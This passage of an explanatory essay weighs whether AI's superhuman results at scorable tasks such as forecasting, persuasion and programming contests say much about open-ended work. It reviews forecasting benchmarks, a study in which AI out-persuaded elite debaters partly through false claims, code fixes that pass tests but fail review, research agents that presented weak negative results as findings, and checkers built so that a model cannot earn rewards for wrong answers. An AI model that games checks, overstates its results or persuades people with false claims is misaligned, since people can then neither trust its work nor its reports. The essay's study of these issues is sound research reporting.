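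The same pattern can appear without any transfer. Suppose a developer releases three models and trains each on more mathematics and more law than the last, as in this invented example:

| Model | Mathematics problems in training | Legal problems in training | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million | 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| Second | 2 million | 2 million | 50% | 40% |
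| Third | 4 million | 4 million | 60% | 50% |

Because the developer worked on both at once, the two scores are perfectly correlated even if practice at mathematics did nothing for law. Larger models and better data could also raise both scores together. To find out whether mathematics helped, the developer would have to train another model on 4 million mathematics problems and only 1 million legal ones. If its law score stayed at 30%, the mathematics training did not transfer to law.

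A common factor is still useful for prediction. As long as companies keep improving their models at many tasks at once, a model with a high mathematics score will probably also be good at other tasks the companies care about. The prediction is less reliable for tasks they neglect. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is much weaker at chess than at programming.

The decisive experiment would be to train otherwise identical models with and without mathematics and compare them on tasks that neither had practised. Only the companies that build the strongest models can do this with those models, because only they control the training data. They would also need to publish the results.

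## Forecasting and persuasion: two predictions made in advance

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They applied this particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Nobody can score an election forecast until officials have counted the votes, and no proof verifier can show whether an argument will change a person's mind.

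Both predictions rest on their view that irreducible error leaves little room above human performance. They admitted that the predictions were not fully precise, because they didn't know how much allowance to make for two minor human weaknesses, limited patience when persuading and poor calibration when forecasting. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, events they rate at 80% happen only 70% of the time.

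### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many such events, the average is:

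0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Nobody can do better than this on average. In general, for an event with a true chance *q*:

expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is irreducible error, and the second comes from the forecaster's own mistake. Someone who says 0.8 instead of 0.7 scores 0.22 on average, so a mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions like this one. A forecaster who is always overconfident by the same amount could also remove the mistake with a simple correction, so it is unclear whether an AI system that won only by being better calibrated would refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

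The formula alone doesn't determine the limit, because the best possible forecast depends on what a forecaster can find out. A candidate who seems to have a 70% chance of winning based on the polls might have a 95% chance to someone who has read early local results, which would reduce the lowest possible average from 0.21 to about 0.05. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Robert de Neufville, Telling the Future, 2026) describes how a system from the AI forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a tournament question. De Neufville works with Preseen.

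The apparent limit on forecasting accuracy has moved before. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, who rank among the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The AI Futures Project says that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters.

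### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares how accurately AI systems and superforecasters estimate the probability of future events. Software generates its dataset questions from regularly updated figures on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

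Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. In March 2026 superforecasters still led on both dataset questions and market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

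"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data don't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so some of these systems may be slightly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

A larger problem with the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to estimate how they would do against newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

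The other problem is that entrants see the current market price when they answer a market question. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed the results for all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore have been very hard to beat, and Cassi's narrow lead over the humans is little evidence of whose judgement is better.

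### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. It compares the combined forecast of a team of professional forecasters with that of a team of bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the ranges come from *AI forecasting in 2026*.

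| Tournament | Bot team's score per question | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | Not given |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not given |

The bots were further behind in mid-2025 than in 2024, but within about a year they had almost caught up. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027. The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which implies a 95% range of roughly −6.5 to 6. The bots may have been slightly better or worse than the professionals, but a human lead as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

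This is the closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about teams. Wilson reports that the summer team had ten professionals, four of whom also beat every individual bot. The professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots made a large difference, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1 and a team of the ten best scored −0.3.

Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters now use AI for research. If the professionals in this tournament did so, they had more help than the "simple automated tools" mentioned in the prediction, and tying them would be a stronger result for the bots than it appears.

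### The cup that an AI won

Metaculus also runs an open seasonal cup of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. On September 5 an AI system won the cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

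The entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters, and with only about fifty questions, luck could have had a large effect on the results. De Neufville compares the cup to an exhibition match. Liang's win is good evidence that a well-made bot can compete with strong human forecasters, but the tournaments that include a team of professionals are a better test of the prediction.

### Have the AI superforecasters arrived?

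Two months before that result, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that they had, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The best systems add software to a general language model, which breaks a question into parts, searches for evidence and combines several estimates. Metaculus had estimated that this software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. With that bonus, Alexander put the best systems at about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the professionals, and their scores were rising by about 0.9 points a month:

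months to parity = (36 − 31) / 0.9 ≈ 5.6

His conclusion was more cautious than his title. He thought the best bots and the best humans were too close to tell apart, with the bots perhaps very slightly ahead in finance and the humans very slightly ahead in everything else. But he expected bots to be well ahead of the best humans within a year if the trend continued. He called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case, because if AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, the same might happen with other skills.

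Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, disagrees on both points in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. The study found that markets predicted sports results and film revenues only slightly better than very simple statistical models. He concludes that most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. He also thinks this would be weak evidence about other tasks, because he considers forecasting an exception and expects most other areas to follow the pattern of chess, mathematics and programming.

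In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replied that sport is an unusually bad place to look for room for improvement, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches even. In Reeves's data, a model that accounted for how good the two teams were beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. A prediction market beat the better model by another 0.4 points. Alexander put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

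His point about sport is sound, but it may also apply to forecasting tournaments, because organisers have little reason to ask about elections whose winner is obvious. The scores so far can't settle the dispute, because both men expected AI to roughly match the best humans and they disagree about what happens afterwards.

By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The summer tournament supports "equal". Alexander added that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was improving at such questions but was still behind top superforecasters. Governments and companies often need conditional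 forecasts to see what their choices would change.

### Why profits are weaker evidence

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio over the summer of 2026. Alexander met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

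Such profits may be real, but they show that a system beat other bettors, not trained forecasters. Alexander points out that AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, so it can earn more than an equally accurate person. Preseen finished outside the top five in the summer cup. People also hear more about founders who made money than about those who lost it, whereas a tournament publishes every entrant's score.

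### Learning from events that have already happened

A forecast can be scored clearly, but only after the event, so forecasters learn slowly. Someone who predicts events five years ahead will get few results in a career. AI developers can partly avoid this wait by giving a system only the information available before a past event, asking for a forecast and checking it immediately. They can then change the system and repeat the question as often as they like, whereas a person would remember the answer. Developers can get quick feedback from a historical record that took years to accumulate, as AlphaFold's developers did from the archive of protein structures.

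The method works only if no later information leaks into the system, through its training data or an edited web page. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats earlier claims of superhuman forecasting as inconclusive because they relied on questions whose answers were already known and might have leaked. Tests on future events avoid this problem but have so far mostly covered short periods. The cup lasts four months, and the ForecastBench questions resolved by March 2026 were mainly the shortest-term ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

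### The verdict on forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only geopolitical events, while all these scores mix geopolitics with other subjects. The cups included questions about the election in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran, which clearly qualify, but also questions about hantavirus infections and the price of oil. ForecastBench counts questions about armed conflict and share prices towards the same total. If Alexander is right that bots are strongest in finance, the mixed scores make them look better at geopolitics than they are.

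Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is more relevant because it compares political forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. But it has expert forecasts for only six events, far too few to separate skill from luck.

The forecasting prediction therefore still held in December 2026. No tournament had shown AI to be clearly better than a team of trained people, even on mixed questions. But tournaments had only recently become a serious test of the prediction, because a year and a half earlier AI was too weak to disprove it. If the bots do much better than the professionals on geopolitical questions, the prediction will have failed. Another few years of near-ties would be good evidence for it.

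### Persuasion: AI against champion debaters

Researchers can measure one kind of persuasion within minutes by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which they released in June and later extended. Across four experiments, they analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online.

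In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were general models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

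| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues announced a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

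The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, and the best persuader among them could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They did slightly better on a second attempt, though the gain could have been luck, and AI still led by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found nobody who was reliably better than AI.

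AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to have come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the lead disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy hardly mattered, because participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

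This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about human slowness, but they had listed persuasion among the tasks where people are already near the limit. That was wrong for text conversations between strangers, where AI shifted opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. Their caveat about patience doesn't account for this result, since the slowed-down AI kept conversations going as long as the fast one and still lost its advantage.

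AI's lead over human persuaders may not extend to other settings. Someone speaking face to face can't deliver 300 words in a second, and the experiments didn't include persuaders the participants already knew and trusted. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

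### Is a donation against self-interest?

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to get participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders were canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years and raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect from either.

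Donating 20 pence goes against self-interest in a narrow financial sense. But many people want to help children, and a donor who has just learned what a small gift can achieve may be acting on her own values with better information. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar case in their essay, an earlier test in which AI tried to persuade people to give a bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily. The bonus in that test was £20, compared with £1 here.

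A proper test would need an action that people would refuse if they understood it, such as giving a stranger their bank password or taking a dangerous drug. Researchers can't ethically let participants come to serious harm, so it will be hard to compare AI directly with trained human manipulators. Policy opinions are quick and safe to measure, and developers could use those measurements to train more persuasive models. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study, withholds most of the transcripts partly for that reason.

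Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest is untested. They supported it with the claim that human persuaders are already close to the best possible, which does not hold for text conversations. The prediction could still be right, since a person who can be talked out of an opinion may still refuse to hand over her savings, but they now need another reason to expect it.

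## Software, research and other work without a cheap score

Hackenburg and colleagues could run thousands of persuasion experiments because a failed argument harms nobody. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show what happens to a training loop like AlphaZero's when a failure on the road can kill someone.

### Self-driving cars

Better software lets self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, the cars collect more realistic data, and engineers use the data to improve the software. AlphaZero completed a similar process in hours. The process took more than two decades for cars because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

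Serious crashes are also rare, so it takes a lot of driving to find out whether a car is safe. Suppose people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. A fleet that was exactly as dangerous would drive *n* million miles without a fatal crash with probability:

probability of no fatal crash = e^(−*n*/100)

The chance that cars no safer than human drivers would go without a death falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company would need about that much driving without a death before its record was good evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Minor crashes are more common, so they provide feedback sooner, but they are only indirect evidence about deaths.

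The difficulty of getting feedback delayed working self-driving cars for a long time but didn't prevent them. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google DeepMind, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was selling them in several American cities by 2025. Its cars operate only in areas the company has chosen, so they can't yet replace a human driver everywhere.

An AI system may fall short at practical work because it lacks the capability, because it lacks information that the people around it have, because it can do the task but fails too often to be relied on, or because people haven't adopted it yet. Only the first reason counts directly against inferring general capability from superhuman results. The line between incapable and unreliable isn't sharp, though, since someone who drives well only on most days isn't a good driver.

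A system can also score well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made.

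### Programs that pass the tests

Software offers the closest comparison with contests, because AI systems already beat the best programmers when hidden tests decide the winner. In a working project, a change has to do more than pass tests. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version of the program, and they have to be able to understand and modify the code later.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compared the two standards. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that scores each fix with automatic tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They also reviewed some of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure:

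adjusted score = share of AI fixes accepted / share of human fixes accepted

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

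METR doesn't claim that the rejections show a basic limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected fix. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now. The study is stronger evidence that the tests were much easier to satisfy than the maintainers.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that people wrote these problem descriptions and tests while working together, often after long discussions. A test written to confirm one particular change may reject a different correct solution. In that case the model lacks context, and it couldn't work out from programming skill alone which solution the maintainers had agreed on.

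### Does AI make experienced programmers faster?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how long people take to finish real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers at METR's expense. The developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and chance determined whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. The researchers calculated:

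change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

Time on a fixed task is a good measure because AI can't improve it by writing longer programs or splitting one job into several. But it only measures how much AI helped particular people, and these developers were unusually hard to help because they had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted less than 44% of its suggestions, and many said it didn't know things about the project that nobody had written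 down. This suggests that both missing context and unreliability limited how much AI could help. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster with AI, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

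METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An experiment could miss a large benefit if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten take 44 hours with AI and 80 without, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the last two, the experiment will show no saving.

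METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and people and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably disappeared by the end of the year, but the experiment doesn't reliably show how much time AI was saving.

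### A company that doubled its output

A company's own records include the tasks that developers might withhold from an experiment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company that gave its engineers unlimited access to commercial AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged.

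The company reached the goal in ten months. Pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, while allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output. Two other statistical methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, which chance could plausibly explain. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

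Setting a target for pull requests also gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. They don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo didn't rise. But a pull request counts the same whether it adds an important feature or an unused button, so these figures don't show how much the extra code was worth.

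Reviewing the code became harder. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The benefit also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. This fits Becker and colleagues' finding that AI was least useful in large, mature projects. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

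### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI at stages closer to the people who use the software. They used data on more than 100,000 people from the code-sharing website GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

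| What the researchers counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain is 180% when measured in commits but 30% when measured in releases, which are closer to what users get.

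Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Code is of little use until somebody has reviewed it, combined it with other changes and prepared a release. They estimate how easily a large amount of AI output can make up for a limited amount of human work at the next stage, and find that it can do so only poorly. Their estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, corresponds to a formula of this kind, where giving the two inputs equal weight is an assumption for illustration:

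output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and increasing it tenfold raises output to 1.26. Even unlimited code wouldn't raise output noticeably further unless people also did more work.

The effect on users was smaller still. More new apps appeared in several of the largest app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet; the data aren't enough to tell which.

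Slow adoption of AI-written code may not explain the whole gap, because reviewing changes and deciding what to build also take skill. If AI did these tasks as well as the best engineers, companies could in time hand them over. The company that He and colleagues studied has begun to do this with review. The bottleneck is therefore weak evidence about AI's ability to write programs, and it doesn't show whether people keep the other stages because AI does them badly or because companies haven't reorganised.

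### AI research with a score

AI companies hope to use AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Some of this work is easy to score. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up the code for training a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass correctness checks. Claude can rewrite the code, time it and try again.

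Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement in a year, but the possible speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that Claude does research 52 times as well. The figures also come from Anthropic, which chose the task and tested its own models.

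The task is much like a heuristic programming contest, with a fixed goal and a score within minutes. AI does well in such contests, so the result is believable, but it adds little to what the contests had already shown about research. A researcher also has to decide which idea to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was designed for. The answers weren't public, so the agents couldn't have learned them in training or found them online.

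The experiment worked as follows:

1. The original authors wrote down their research question without hinting at a promising approach.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full access to the internet.
3. The agent could ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts, then run more experiments and revise.
4. The original authors graded the finished paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

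The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second test of one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier papers, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things such as dealing with a fault in the agent software, extending a deadline and asking for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

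Their judgement was much worse. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that a few failed attempts don't show that no method can work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

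These failures are the best evidence of missing capability in this kind of work. The agents had money left, and the AI reviewers had already told them about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mainly added caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

But two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. They were also co-authors of the study, along with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose general view of AI the result supports. No person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on theirs. The scores were low enough that a small bias wouldn't have changed the verdict, but a larger study with other graders could find that agents fail more or less often.

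Other developers have submitted AI-written papers for blind peer review, with some success. Kirgis and colleagues report that one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Blind review removes the graders' bias, but its outcomes depend heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that succeed.

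AI reviewers might one day supply the missing score, which developers could use to train better research agents. The reviewers rejected the agents' drafts in about fifteen rounds of review, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

### Long office tasks

Most office work requires less originality than a research paper, but it can involve many steps and several programs. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives midway and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

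In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it earned an average of about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, with tasks that take a person about two minutes.

Length alone could explain much of that drop. If an agent needs 300 correct steps in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing is:

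0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

An agent that couldn't correct its mistakes would have to get 99.77% of the steps right to finish the task half the time. Real agents can correct mistakes, but those in the test spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

Results on other long tasks are far better. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are different models, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and a long task is probably easier when all the necessary information is available at the start and doesn't change.

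*OSWorld 2.0* helps to tell whether an agent failed for lack of context or lack of capability. When a task depends on something only the user knows, the agent can get it by asking a simulated user, but agents often guessed instead. They also overlooked messages that arrived while they were working and forgot instructions they had already read. The information was available in these cases, but the agents failed to get it or keep track of it.

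The scores may not stay this low. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came out after the June results, and both did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. *OSWorld 2.0* also uses a largely automatic checker, which inspects an average of 27 points per task in the files, messages and forms that an agent leaves behind. Developers can build similar checkers for training, so a higher score would show progress on long office tasks but not necessarily on work that nobody can score automatically.

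## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases differ in where the feedback came from, how clear the objective was, how general the system was, and what carried over to other tasks.

| Case | Feedback | Objective | System | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Result of each game, at once | Clear | Narrow engines; general models play like strong amateurs | Methods of search, but no skill at other tasks |
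| Go | Result of each self-play game, at once | Clear | Narrow | The algorithm worked for chess and shogi after new training |
| Poker and video games | Payoffs and scores from simulated games | Clear | Mostly narrow; general models in new puzzle games | Little from the narrow systems; general models learned unfamiliar puzzles |
| Protein structures | Comparison with an archive that took decades to build | Clear | Narrow | The approach extended to other molecules, with weaker results where data was scarce |
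| Programming contests | Automatic tests that people had written | Clear | General models with added software | The same models do other work; the effect of contest practice is unknown |
| Mathematics | Proof checkers, or slow reading by experts | Clear for proofs, unclear for which questions matter | Mostly general models | Some gains on other reasoning tests |
| Forecasting and persuasion | Real or past events; opinion ratings within minutes | Clear score, but lasting effects are harder to judge | General models, often with added software | General models out-persuaded trained people in text |
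| Software, research and office work | Tests for some parts; reviewers, users and time for the rest | Partly unspecified | General models | Engineering skill, but much less research judgement |

AI does best where a computer can score an attempt quickly and reliably, and it has done much worse at research that experts have to judge.

### The cheap-feedback objection

The cheap-feedback objection explains this pattern and draws a conclusion from it:

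1. AI has become superhuman only at tasks with cheap feedback and clear objectives.
2. The methods that made it superhuman need a great deal of such feedback.
3. Open-ended tasks, such as running a company or choosing a research question, don't supply it.
4. Skill learned from cheap feedback transfers poorly to tasks that lack it.
5. Superhuman results are therefore weak evidence that AI will become superhuman at open-ended tasks.

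In his 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gave creativity as his main example of a task that nobody can verify. He said researchers don't understand human creativity well enough to write clear tests for it.

Reddy M and Karmakar define the kind of checker the objection refers to. Its verdicts must be accurate, and checking an attempt must take far less effort than producing one. It must also stay reliable when a system is trained against it, so that the system can't regularly earn rewards for wrong answers. The rules of chess meet all these conditions. A human rater may judge ordinary answers well but fail once a model has learned to write answers that only look good.

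Chess, Go, poker and programming contests fit the objection easily, but protein structures fit it less well. DeepMind could get feedback easily only because scientists had already built an archive of structures, and other fields could build archives too.

Mathematics casts doubt on the claim that some tasks simply don't supply cheap feedback, because AI itself has made proofs much easier to check.

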